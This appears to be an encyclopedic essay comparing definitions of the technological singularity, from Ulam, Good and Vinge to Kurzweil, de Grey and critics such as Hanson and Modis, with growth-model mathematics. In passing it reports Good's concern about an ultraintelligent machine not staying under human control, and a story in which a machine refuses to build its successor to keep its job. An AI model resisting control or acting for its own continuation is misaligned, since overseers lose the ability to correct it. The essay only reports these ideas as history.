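# Definitions of the technological singularity: technology on which people depend, or smarter-than-human intelligence

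## What the word singularity means and what a definition must settle

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point in history, caused by technology, after which human life would no longer continue in its familiar form. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century, and philosophers, futurists and builders of artificial intelligence later took it up. They disagree about what the turning point is. Many use the word only for the arrival of minds more intelligent than human ones, while others mean a period of very fast technological change. One definition is an asymptotically rapid increase in technology on which humans depend, which does not mention intelligence.

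### Ulam's report of von Neumann

This use of the word comes from a single sentence in an obituary. After the mathematician John von Neumann died in February 1957, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote a long account of his life and work for the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann* (1958), Ulam recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live. He wrote that these seemed to be leading to an "essential singularity" in human history, after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

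Ulam does not mention intelligent machines in that sentence or near it. Just before it, he reports von Neumann's worry that people may one day stop caring about abstract science, and just after it, he turns to von Neumann's sense of humour. A few pages later, Ulam describes von Neumann's work on computing machines, a theory of automata and the nervous system. That was an obvious place to name thinking machines as the cause of the singularity, but he did not do so.

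Ulam's account of the singularity remark is only one sentence long, though, and it is second-hand. He puts quotation marks around the remark about science but not around the one about the singularity, so the word "singularity" may be his rather than von Neumann's. In his letter to Robert Oppenheimer (1957), the physicist who directed the Institute for Advanced Study, Ulam describes the first draft as "written in haste", with time left for changes.

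Von Neumann's 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?* is better evidence of what he had in mind. He argued that technology had been speeding up since the eighteenth century, while people's reaction times and habits had stayed the same. People therefore used faster technology mostly to run larger operations in the same time, not to finish sooner, and these operations spread over more of the Earth's surface and under larger political units. By the middle of the twentieth century they had grown to the size of the planet and could not expand further to absorb more acceleration. His examples were nuclear energy, automation, better communications and control of the climate. The automatic machines in the essay calculate, keep accounts and run factories, but none is more intelligent than its makers. The essay is recognisably about the subject of the conversation that Ulam reported, but it ends more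 calmly. Von Neumann thought that humanity would probably come through, "after varying amounts of trouble".

Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who did most to tie the word to superhuman intelligence, read Ulam's sentence the same way. In *What is the Singularity?*, Vinge (1993) wrote that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of "normal progress". In a 2001 interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he called von Neumann's notion "not quite the same thing" as his own. This concession is more believable because Vinge had good reason to want so famous a forerunner.

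### The mathematical sense and the black hole

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving properly. Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, quotes Wiktionary's definition of it as a value at which the function has no derivative, that is, no definite slope. The function 1/x has a singularity at zero because it grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. The absolute value of x also has a singularity at zero, without being infinite there, because its curve turns a sharp corner. Popular accounts usually refer to the kind that involves infinity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the name to the point where a function breaks down, usually because it has grown towards infinity, and takes that function to be the rate of progress.

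Ulam's phrase was "essential singularity", a technical term in the theory of complex functions. It means a point near which a function neither settles towards a value nor simply goes to infinity. In every neighbourhood of the point, however small, the function comes as close as one likes to every number. Ulam may have meant "essential" only in the everyday sense, but one page later he writes that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation", a term from the same theory. Analytic continuation extends a function step by step from a region where it is known into one where it is not, and it works along any path that does not run into a singularity. Ulam does not connect the two remarks. If they are connected, his singularity is a place where extrapolation from the past fails, and nothing has to become infinite there.

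Physicists use the word for a place where a theory's quantities become infinite, such as the centre of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity give matter an infinite density. Vinge borrowed this picture in a 1983 magazine piece, reprinted in part by the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, which said the coming transition would be as impenetrable as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The image is slightly inaccurate, because an outside observer's view into a black hole is blocked by its event horizon, the surface from behind which no light returns, and not by the singularity at the centre. Many later writers confuse the mathematical sense, which suggests a quantity that grows without limit, with the picture from physics, which suggests a future that nobody can see into, and don't notice that either could occur alone.

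### Three questions

Ulam's sentence does not specify which technology is accelerating or how to measure the acceleration. "Ever accelerating" could mean that progress will become infinitely fast, or only that it will keep getting faster. The sentence also doesn't explain why human affairs could not continue. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) sorts such questions using a scheme from a 2012 volume by Amnon Eden and colleagues. On this scheme, a singularity hypothesis consists of a quantity, the claim that its growth will accelerate, and the claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

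The scheme needs one adjustment to cover definitions as well as forecasts. A definition can involve people through a break in history, but it can also involve them as the standard of measurement or as users of the technology. So anyone who defines the singularity has to settle what increases, how fast it increases, and how the increase relates to human beings.

The intelligence definition, which covers every version that requires minds more intelligent than human ones, concerns an increase in intelligence. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes a rapid increase to superintelligence, meaning intelligence far above human levels, as each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. Human intelligence is the standard of comparison, and the condition can hold even if nobody uses the new minds or knows about them. Chalmers's description specifies the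 speed only as "rapid". Writers in this tradition generally treat speed as a consequence of machines being able to design better machines, and they differ about how fast they expect the increase to be. Thorstad reports that Chalmers models the process with exponential growth and that most others assume something faster.

The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey proposed the dependence definition, under which the singularity is an asymptotically rapid increase in any kind of technology on which humans depend. Speed is part of this definition, whereas under the intelligence definition it is only a likely consequence. People figure in it as those who rely on the technology and whose lives change with it, rather than as the standard for measuring intelligence. A superhuman mind that its makers isolated and never consulted would therefore meet the intelligence definition but not this one. Runaway progress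 in medicine or energy could satisfy de Grey's definition even if no mind ever exceeded the human level.

Ulam's sentence is closer to the second definition, since it is about technology and the conduct of human life. It falls short of that definition because it contains nothing about dependence and because "ever accelerating" is weaker than "asymptotically rapid".

### Exponential growth and finite-time growth

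Here x is the level of technology or of intelligence, x′ is the speed at which x grows, x₀ is the starting value of x, and k is a constant. This makes the generous assumption that a single number can measure that level.

In the simplest kind of self-reinforcing growth, x grows in proportion to how much of it there already is:

x′ = kx, which gives x = x₀·e^(kt).

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so each doubling takes as long as the one before. In a talk on atomic defence, von Neumann gave the example of computing machines, whose capacity had nearly doubled every year since 1945, which over ten years comes to a factor of about a thousand. An exponential curve eventually passes any finite level, but its value is finite on every date.

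Now suppose that progress also raises the percentage rate, because better technology makes people, or machines, quicker at improving technology. If the percentage rate rises in step with x itself, then

x′ = kx².

Dividing both sides by x² and integrating gives 1/x = 1/x₀ − kt. The reciprocal of x falls in a straight line, and a falling straight line reaches zero. When 1/x reaches zero, x is infinite, and this happens at

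t = 1/(k·x₀).

The curve has a vertical asymptote, a date that it approaches ever more steeply and never crosses. Mathematicians call this curve hyperbolic, and they call the general kind of growth it shows finite-time growth.

Take x₀ = 1 and k = 0.02 a year, so that both curves start out growing at 2 per cent.

| Year | Exponential, x′ = kx | Finite-time, x′ = kx² | Yearly growth rate of the finite-time curve |
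|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 2.5% |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2 | 4% |
| 40 | 2.23 | 5 | 10% |
| 49 | 2.7 | 50 | 100% |
| 50 | 2.72 | infinite | infinite |

The difference comes from the doubling times. On the exponential curve, every doubling takes about 35 years. On the finite-time curve, the first takes 25 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 50 years. Thorstad points out that growing a thousandfold at a steady 2 per cent takes almost 350 years. The finite-time curve reaches a thousand times its starting value less than three weeks before the end of year 50.

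For the first ten years, however, the two curves are nearly the same, and nobody could tell them apart using real, noisy measurements. Whether and when a vertical asymptote occurs also depends heavily on the assumed power of x. Any power above one eventually produces an asymptote, while a power of exactly one never does. With x to the power 1.1 instead of x squared, and the same starting numbers, the asymptote arrives in year 500. Predicting a singularity in the strict sense therefore requires evidence about how strongly progress feeds back on itself, which a record of fast growth does not provide.

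A model that fits past growth well can still fail later, because the feedback driving that growth may weaken. Thorstad describes a model that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published in 1960, in which continued hyperbolic growth would make the world's population infinite by 2026. The population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but growth then slowed, and the projection Thorstad cites has the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. When a model goes to infinity on a certain date, it is sensible to conclude that it will stop applying before then.

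### "Asymptotic", strictly and loosely

Strictly, then, an "asymptotically rapid" increase is finite-time growth, meaning that the curve has a vertical asymptote at a particular date. Exponential growth does not qualify at any percentage rate. The word "asymptotic" alone does not convey this, since a curve that levels off, as population is expected to, also has an asymptote, but a horizontal one. The word "rapid" is needed to show that the asymptote is vertical.

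Taken literally, such a definition would never apply to anything, because no stock of real machines or medicines becomes infinite. It can apply to a trend in which progress closely follows a curve that reaches infinity at a finite time, then departs from it near the end. Most people who use this language mean something looser still. *The Unmasking of True Human Nature* (de Grey, 2009) describes a common expectation that progress will speed up to a rate which, "if not actually infinite", so far exceeds our imagination that there is no point in trying to predict life afterwards. In a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler, also quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, a character explains the singularity as the time when the effort to keep up with change "will overwhelm us". Vinge's 1993 essay describes an "exponential runaway", although exponential growth does not reach infinity in a finite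 time.

The loose sense is respectable, but it changes where the date comes from. A finite-time curve has one special moment, which anyone who knows k and x₀ can calculate, but an exponential curve has none. If a curve doubles every 35 years, moving 35 years along it and halving the vertical scale gives the same picture, so the "knee" where it seems to take off depends only on how someone drew the graph. If progress is exponential, the date of the singularity therefore has to come from something other than the curve, such as when machines overtake human intelligence or when people can no longer follow what is happening. The second of these will come sooner for some people than for others.

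## Good and Vinge, 1965 to 1993: machines more intelligent than people

The statistician I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaking colleague of Alan Turing, thought the decisive event would be the creation of the first machine that thinks better than people. He argued that such a machine would start a runaway increase in machine intelligence.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine has to beat the best person in every field. One that outdid all living mathematicians but was a mediocre lawyer would not meet the definition.

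Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine is far better at it than people are. Since people designed that machine, it could design machines better than itself. Its successors could do the same, and so there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

The first step follows from the definition. The second is plausible, since the people who designed the first machine were presumably working near the limit of human skill, and a much more skilled designer ought to find improvements. But Good did not justify the word "unquestionably". He left the repetition unstated and gave no reason why later improvements should be as large as earlier ones. Suppose the first redesign adds one unit of intelligence and each later redesign adds a fraction r of the one before. If r is one half, the gains are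 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and their total never exceeds 2, however many generations of machines there are. If r is one or more, the total grows without limit. The definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not fix r, which depends on how quickly designing better machines gets harder.

The definition is also stricter than the argument requires. Good's reasoning uses only the machine's ability to design machines, so a machine that surpassed people at that and nothing else could start the explosion without being ultraintelligent. The explosion might therefore begin before the ultraintelligent machine that was supposed to cause it exists, which is a problem for using that machine's arrival to date the singularity.

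Good answered two objections. The first came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself by acquiring new equipment, until nobody would recognise it. B. V. Bowden raised the second on British television in 1962, saying there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, since people can already make human brains by having children. Good agreed that a merely human-level machine would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. He did not further defend this substantial premise about costs.

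Good also wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, so long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The explosion doesn't depend on this proviso, because a disobedient machine could design its successors just as well as a docile one. Good left the proviso out when he repeated the claim in his conclusions, but he still acknowledged that the machine might do harm. He put its value at a "megakeynes", a million times the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world, and added that "the sign is uncertain", since the human race might become redundant.

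Good did not call any of this a singularity. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century and that it would transform society "in an unimaginable way", but no one had built one by the century's end.

Good's earlier versions of the argument described a different kind of explosion. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) already described a machine designing a better machine, followed by an "explosion" in which machines take over the problems of science and technology and people no longer need to work. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) predicted an "explosive development in science", with medicine making giant strides every month, and guessed that it would come in 1978. A note defines "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". This explosion is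 in the results of thinking, and an observer could detect it by counting discoveries. By 1965 Good was applying the word to intelligence itself. The 1962 essay is therefore closer to the view of the singularity as a speed-up in technology, although it still treats superhuman machines as the main cause.

Good also considered what would happen if machine intelligence had an upper limit. Machines within that limit would be "fantastically useful" and would transform research and trade, but he did not count this as the explosive development. The main hope for that would be "specially bred men and women". So even when he measured the explosion by its pace, he expected it to come only from better minds.

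### Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence

Vernor Vinge named this event the singularity. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he describes his opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni* as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". In that piece, the source of his black-hole comparison, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own.

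Ten years later he worked the idea out at length for a symposium that NASA sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the essay whose opening part contains his remark about von Neumann, compares the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. He names its "precise cause" as the creation, through technology, of entities with greater than human intelligence, and he lists four ways in which this could happen:

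- Engineers develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The connection between a computer and its user becomes so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

Only the first of these is the machine Good described. Good expected people and computers working closely together to produce the best intellectual work, but only until an ultraintelligent machine arrived. Vinge called this partnership intelligence amplification and treated it as a route to the singularity in its own right. He thought it was probably easier than artificial intelligence, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in human beings.

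The wider list makes the threshold harder to find. Vinge wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test then available. He clearly did not think this meant the singularity had arrived by 1993, but he gave no test for distinguishing a well-equipped person from a superhuman one. In a 1998 message to the Extropians mailing list, an online forum for futurists, Vinge discussed "Metaman", a scenario in which humanity and its machines merge into one large organism. He recalled that someone in the audience at a 1982 conference thought this version of the singularity had happened centuries earlier.

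Vinge distinguished "weakly superhuman" minds, which are human-equivalent minds running faster, from "strongly superhuman" minds, which differ in kind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever reach a human insight. Weak superhumanity is much easier to define, since it is only a matter of clock speed. But Vinge thought that the best guesses about life after the singularity would come from thinking about strong superhumanity, though he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what that kind would be like.

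Vinge argued for a speed-up by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, which works through trials in the world. People can run "what if's" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that run such simulations at much higher speeds would, he argued, be as far removed from the human past as people are from the lower animals. They would also create still more intelligent minds, at shorter and shorter intervals. This goes a little further than Good's argument because it gives a reason that thinking speed should matter. But a mind that thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for its experiments, and Vinge's comparison does not cover problems that nobody can simulate.

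Vinge based his date on the steady improvement of computer hardware, on which the first three routes largely depend. In a later reprint, he added that the fourth also depends on it indirectly. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence were created before 2005 or after 2030, and he expected the "human era" to end shortly afterward. He gave calendar dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that enthusiasts had been promising such things within thirty years for the past thirty years. In 2003 Vinge still thought the range was reasonable. As of December 2026, the range has four years left.

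### "A glut of technical riches"

Just after quoting Ulam's report, Vinge says most plainly what he means by the word: "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." Without it, he says, there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He cites *The Coming of the Golden Age*, a 1969 book in which the biologist Gunther Stent predicted the end of progress.

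Under this definition, cheap energy, cures for most diseases and computers a million times faster than today's would not together be a singularity, however quickly they arrived, if ordinary human minds were still the most intelligent.

With the words "for me", Vinge stipulates how he will use the term. His remark about the glut is a prediction, which he argues for later in the essay, where he imagines that the singularity never happens. Researchers at a 1992 workshop disagreed widely about how far computers fell short of the brain, and the most pessimistic view put the gap at ten orders of magnitude. If that were right, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the increasingly complex design work. There would be very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up". He thought people would probably see the period as a golden age,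 and that it would also be "an end of progress". He noted that Stent himself had said transhuman intelligence would be enough to upset his forecast.

Vinge returned to this point in 1998, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked him about a case in which engineers could build almost anything atom by atom but nobody had built a superintelligence. Bostrom expected very fast progress by present standards but no singularity, because designing complex machines and medical instruments would still be a huge task. Vinge agreed, and predicted that progress as a whole would level off. He also offered a half-serious law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", though he said he was not claiming it was true. It states that the most software can achieve grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. If hardware power H grows exponentially, so that H = H₀·e^(gt), then its logarithm is log H₀ + gt, which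 grows in a straight line over time. Exponential progress in hardware would therefore improve software by only a fixed amount each year.

He reasons that progress keeps producing harder design problems, that human minds can manage only so much complexity, and that progress must therefore stall without better minds. The economist Robin Hanson disputed the second step, arguing that groups of people already understand things and run systems that no single member could, so one mind's limits need not apply to humanity as a whole.

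If Vinge is right about this, his definition excludes nothing that could happen, because technology never runs away without superhuman minds. If Hanson is right, people with ordinary minds and good tools might keep progress accelerating for a long time. Vinge's definition would then exclude a real possibility, and his only ground for doing so would be his personal view, which he signals with the words "for me".

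People do not come to depend on riches they never absorb, so Vinge's glut would probably not be a singularity under the dependence definition either. The two definitions disagree about a case he did not expect, in which technology advances rapidly without superhuman minds and people build their lives around it.

### Cause, pace and unpredictability

Elsewhere in the essay, Vinge calls the "intellectual runaway" the essence of the singularity. This is a second essence, because a superhuman mind could exist without setting off a runaway. He also describes the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded", and says that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". He thus combines a cause (superhuman minds), a pace (a runaway) and a limit on prediction, which Eliezer Yudkowsky later assigned to three separate schools of thought. Each can occur without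 the others. Superhuman minds might take a century to change much, and a world war could make the future unpredictable without them.

For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) invited 34 people, including Good and Stent, to comment on the concept. Thirteen did, though neither Good nor Stent was among them, and Vinge then replied. Bostrom asked Vinge how his definition would apply if superintelligence arrived and progress became extremely fast, but the future turned out to be predictable. Would there have been no singularity, or would there have been one that Vinge had misdescribed?

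Vinge answered by reducing his idea to two points: that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called the extreme speed "just a plausible side effect". His idea therefore requires superhuman intelligence but not extreme speed, and he expected a milder form of unpredictability to follow.

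Vinge had good reason to soften the claim about unpredictability, which drew the most criticism. In 1993 he had written that the new era might be strange because minds could copy and merge parts of themselves and communicate far faster than speech allows. The commenters quoted other remarks in which he compared people's understanding of such minds to a goldfish's understanding of people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly, whereas people can, and have sciences devoted to how minds work. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that uncertain predictions can still be useful, and that even a superintelligence would run into physical limits, such as the apparent impossibility of signalling faster than light. Bostrom objected that if nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody has any reason to try to make it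 go well.

These objections are strong, and Vinge conceded much of the argument. He said that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson and increasingly found a more level-headed picture plausible, in which the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's but would have extraordinarily good intuition. Intuitively, he still favoured the strong claim. "Qualitatively less understandable" is hard to object to, as Hanson accepted, but it is also vague enough that people could argue for years about whether it applied.

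Hanson questioned Good's unstated assumption about the pace of improvement. He described a popular picture in which an engineer works on making itself 1 per cent smarter, succeeds, and starts again with a better mind. If every such step is equally hard, each one takes slightly less time than the last. If the first takes a month, infinitely many steps fit into 101 months, or a little over eight years, and the engineer's intelligence becomes infinite by then. But if each step is also 1 per cent harder than the one before, every step takes a month and growth is only exponential. If each is 2 per cent harder, growth is roughly linear.

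Hanson thought that the work gets harder because people make the easy improvements first. He noted that computers had been making engineers more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. He added that a single jump in thinking speed should raise output once but need not raise its growth rate afterwards. His evidence came from tools that assist human designers, who remained the slow part of the process, so it may not apply to machines that replace them. It still shows that better designers don't automatically produce faster progress, a link Good had called unquestionable.

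Max More, a philosopher and a leading figure among the Extropians, disputed the step before that one. He wrote that people already have human-level intelligence and have not yet built anything smarter, so he saw no reason why human-level machines should do so quickly. Even a true superintelligence would have to work through companies, money and slower people, and he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Vinge still believed the transition would be very fast, mainly by analogy with past progress, though he hoped for a slow one because it would be "ever so much safer". In September 1998 he ranked a very rapid takeoff first among the possibilities, and ranked second no singularity at all, because people never learn to manage the complexity of software.

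Vinge was firmer about the mathematics. Peter McCluskey, another commenter, complained that the word "singularity" encouraged apocalyptic thinking and suggested renaming the idea. Vinge agreed that the word's greatest weakness is its suggestion that something becomes infinite, "which I certainly did not mean". He had chosen it to mean a point where a simple, smooth model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it. His concept therefore does not include growth to infinity in finite time, even as an ideal, and differs from any definition that requires an asymptote.

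Nielsen's other objection concerned the cause, the one part that Vinge had kept without qualification. He argued that superhuman machines might have no interest in the things people care about. Bacteria and humans can each claim to be the dominant species on Earth, he wrote, and superintelligent machines might likewise take over a niche that people do not occupy. Vinge found this plausible, and added that people might not recognise such a creation as an intelligence and might take it for a force of nature. In one of his future scenarios, the singularity either does not happen or "is not recognizable". This follows from a definition that specifies what kind of mind must exist but not how it affects people, though it is a strange thing to say of an event that was supposed to end the human era.

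Hanson, exasperated by the end, wrote that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge's dramatic opinions about dates and speed were not part of the concept. This is a fair reading of the 1998 messages, and Vinge kept to that meaning. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he identified the essential change as the development of creativity and intellect that surpasses "present-day humans".

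## Kurzweil, 1999 to 2024: very fast technological change

Vinge regarded extreme speed as a likely side effect of superhuman minds. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, known for machines that read text and recognise speech, started with speed instead. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he recalls predicting in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, conversing in writing so well that nobody could tell it from a person. He set out his account of the singularity in a 2001 essay, a 2005 book and its 2024 sequel, changing his definition along the way.

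### Pace and its effect on human life

*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and affects people so deeply, that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". Kurzweil's magazine article *Reinventing humanity* defines it in almost the same way, as change so "fast and far-reaching" that human existence will never be the same.

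This definition sets two conditions, pace and effect, and neither requires a mind. Like de Grey's definition, it would cover runaway progress in medicine or energy but not a superhuman mind that nobody consulted. Even Vinge's "glut of technical riches" might count if people absorbed it and lived differently as a result. Kurzweil also describes the singularity as a period, so it need not begin on a particular day, whereas Good and Vinge were waiting for someone to create something.

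The definition's weakness is that it doesn't specify how fast change must be. Farming and the steam engine also changed human life irreversibly. Kurzweil gives a standard in a set of questions and answers about the book, where he says the singularity comes when technical progress is too fast for unenhanced human intelligence to follow. He calls machines that match human intelligence "just the precursor".

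### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil expects such a pace because of what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, builds it up in steps:

- Evolution uses the methods that one stage has produced to create the next stage. Engineers, for example, design new computers with the help of existing ones.
- Progress therefore speeds up exponentially, and so do its "returns", such as speed and cost-effectiveness.
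- As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more money and effort into it. This makes the rate of exponential growth itself grow.
- Any particular method eventually exhausts its potential. A new method, or paradigm, then replaces it, and growth continues.

Kurzweil applies this to biological evolution as well as to technology, which he regards as a continuation of evolution. His best evidence is the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, which he plotted for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000. He found similar trends in computer memory, communications, DNA sequencing and the number of machines on the internet.

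His evidence about progress in general is weaker. He estimates that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, and he plots the shrinking gaps between milestones, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, asked whether such trends come from an arbitrary selection of points. Kurzweil, in *One Half an Argument*, replied that more points only make the trends clearer, and asked whether Lanier thought any calculating device of 1901 offered better value than the machines of 2001. This is a good answer about computers, whose speeds and prices anyone can look up, but it does little to defend the milestones. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil combined fifteen lists of key events from different sources, but the compilers all lived in recent times and knew recent events in more detail than remote ones, so the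 gaps could shrink on every list even if change had been steady.

The 2001 essay also contains a mathematical model. V is computing power per dollar, W is accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, and N is spending on computation. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to the total computing power available, N times V. If spending stays constant, W′ = kW, which is ordinary exponential growth. If spending grows exponentially at a rate c, then

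W′ = k·e^(ct)·W, which gives W = W₀·exp[(k/c)(e^(ct) − 1)].

This is a double exponential, an exponential curve whose percentage growth rate also grows exponentially. (Kurzweil's general solution, as printed, has t² in the exponent and grows more slowly, but the formula he fits to his data is a true double exponential.) A double exponential is steeper than any ordinary exponential, but it is finite on every date, so it has no vertical asymptote.

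Kurzweil's verbal argument would allow faster growth than his model does. He says that people spend more on a technology because it has become more cost-effective. If spending rose in proportion to V, the equation would become W′ = kW², and W would become infinite in a finite time. This does not happen in his model because spending follows a fixed schedule, however good computers become. He accepts that growth stays finite in the 2005 book, where he writes that the growth rates "will still be finite" but will look like a rupture to people without enhanced minds.

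Kurzweil's stated rule, that the rate of progress doubles every decade, does not produce infinite progress in a finite time, although one of his popular illustrations can suggest that it does. Measuring progress in years at the rate of 2000, he says that the world will make twenty years of progress by 2014 and another twenty in the seven years after that. The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, kept halving the time and found that after about 27 years each twenty years of progress would take about eight hours, which he called a "palpable absurdity". This absurd result does not follow from Kurzweil's rule, under which successive steps of twenty years' progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These times, unlike Bess's, shrink too slowly for infinitely many steps to fit into a finite period.

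Kurzweil's own later figures raise a more serious problem. In the sequel, he reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, and that the doubling time is about sixteen months. The formula in the 2001 essay implies an increase of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023. In 2001 he had reported that computing per dollar was doubling every year, so if the two sets of figures measure the same thing, the growth rate has fallen, although under his law it should rise.

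### S-curves and the next technology

*Machines of Loving Grace* describes Kurzweil as treating the law as proof that the singularity is inevitable. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, whose analysis of historical milestones Kurzweil had used in the 2005 book, thinks the same kind of evidence points the other way. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that natural growth never stays exponential. It follows an S-curve, in which growth is proportional both to what has already grown and to the room that is left:

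x′ = kx(1 − x/M),

where M is the ceiling. While x is small, the bracket is close to one and the curve looks exponential. Growth is fastest at half the ceiling and then fades. Rabbits in a fenced field follow such a curve, and so do epidemics and sales of a successful product. Total oil production in the United States fitted an exponential well from 1859 to 1951, and then fell further and further below it.

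Modis tries to estimate how much growth remains. When an S-curve reaches 13 per cent of its ceiling, it is about 15 per cent below the matching exponential, and he thinks most people would notice the difference by then. The ceiling is only about seven times higher than that point. He takes Kurzweil's "knee of the curve" to be the point at which growth begins to affect society seriously. In his historical examples, this happens between 7 and 13 per cent of the ceiling, so at most a fourteenfold increase would remain, far too little for a singularity.

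Kurzweil had already granted in 2001 that each individual technology follows an S-curve, and he expected Moore's law to end by 2019. But he argued that a new technology takes over when an old one stalls. Relays replaced electromechanical calculators, followed by vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and computing power per dollar kept growing through all four changes. He said the approaching end of one method puts pressure on researchers to find the next, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth method.

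Modis answers that a chain of S-curves forms part of a larger S-curve, which also levels off. In *There will be no singularity* (2011), he adds that slow periods separate one curve from the next. Kurzweil agrees that there is a final ceiling, but puts it very high. By his estimate, a two-pound computer at the physical limits could do about ten quadrillion times as much computing as all human brains together. So the two men disagree about how far away the ceiling is, and a curve that has not yet started to level off gives little evidence about the distance.

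Events have gone against Modis's estimates. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that information technology was beginning to reach the knee, and computing power per dollar has since grown far more than fourteenfold. Modis's chart used a narrower measure, the number of transistors on a chip, but Kurzweil's law was always about computing per dollar. Modis also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33 per cent of the population within about ten years, before rising again later. In 2024 Kurzweil wrote that smartphones and social media connected most of the world's people. Still, four successful replacements in one industry do not guarantee a fifth, or show that medicine or transport will behave like computing. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* complains that he chose favourable examples and left out technologies that broke his law.

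The S-curve objection is a bigger problem for Kurzweil's forecast than for his definition, which requires only a period of very fast change. Growth along an S-curve with a high enough ceiling could include such a period before flattening, but it would not meet a definition that requires a vertical asymptote.

### Choosing the year 2045

Exponential curves have no special moment, and no real knee, as Modis also points out, so Kurzweil needs something else to date the singularity. In 2005 he wrote that the trends were just reaching the knee, but in 2024 he wrote that the sharply steepening part had begun in the early 2020s.

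Kurzweil's actual calculation compares computers with brains. In the 2005 book, he estimates that a computer needs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second to reproduce what a human brain does, so ten billion brains come to about 10²⁶. He compares this total with the computing power the world will produce each year.

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
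| World spending on computation per year | $10¹² | $10¹² |
| New capacity produced per year, in calculations per second | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Compared with all human brains | about equal | a billion times greater |

Kurzweil says the early 2030s will not be the singularity, because the amount of computation at that point "does not yet correspond to a profound expansion of our intelligence". He chooses 2045 because he says the billionfold excess of the mid-2040s does correspond to such an expansion.

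AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a reconstruction of this argument by a group that studies forecasts about artificial intelligence, objects that he never explains why the threshold should be a billion. Matching the whole human race every year already sounds disruptive. AI Impacts suggests that a billion might make sense as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should surely have happened. The choice matters a good deal. To go from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in fifteen years, computing power per dollar must double thirty times, or every six months. At that pace, a threshold of a million would bring the singularity forward to about 2040, and a threshold of a thousand to about 2035. If doubling took a full year, as it did when he wrote, the same thirty doublings would last until the early 2060s. (He mentions that specialised chips and shared computers might already provide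 10²⁰ in the early 2030s, which would reduce the number of doublings to twenty.)

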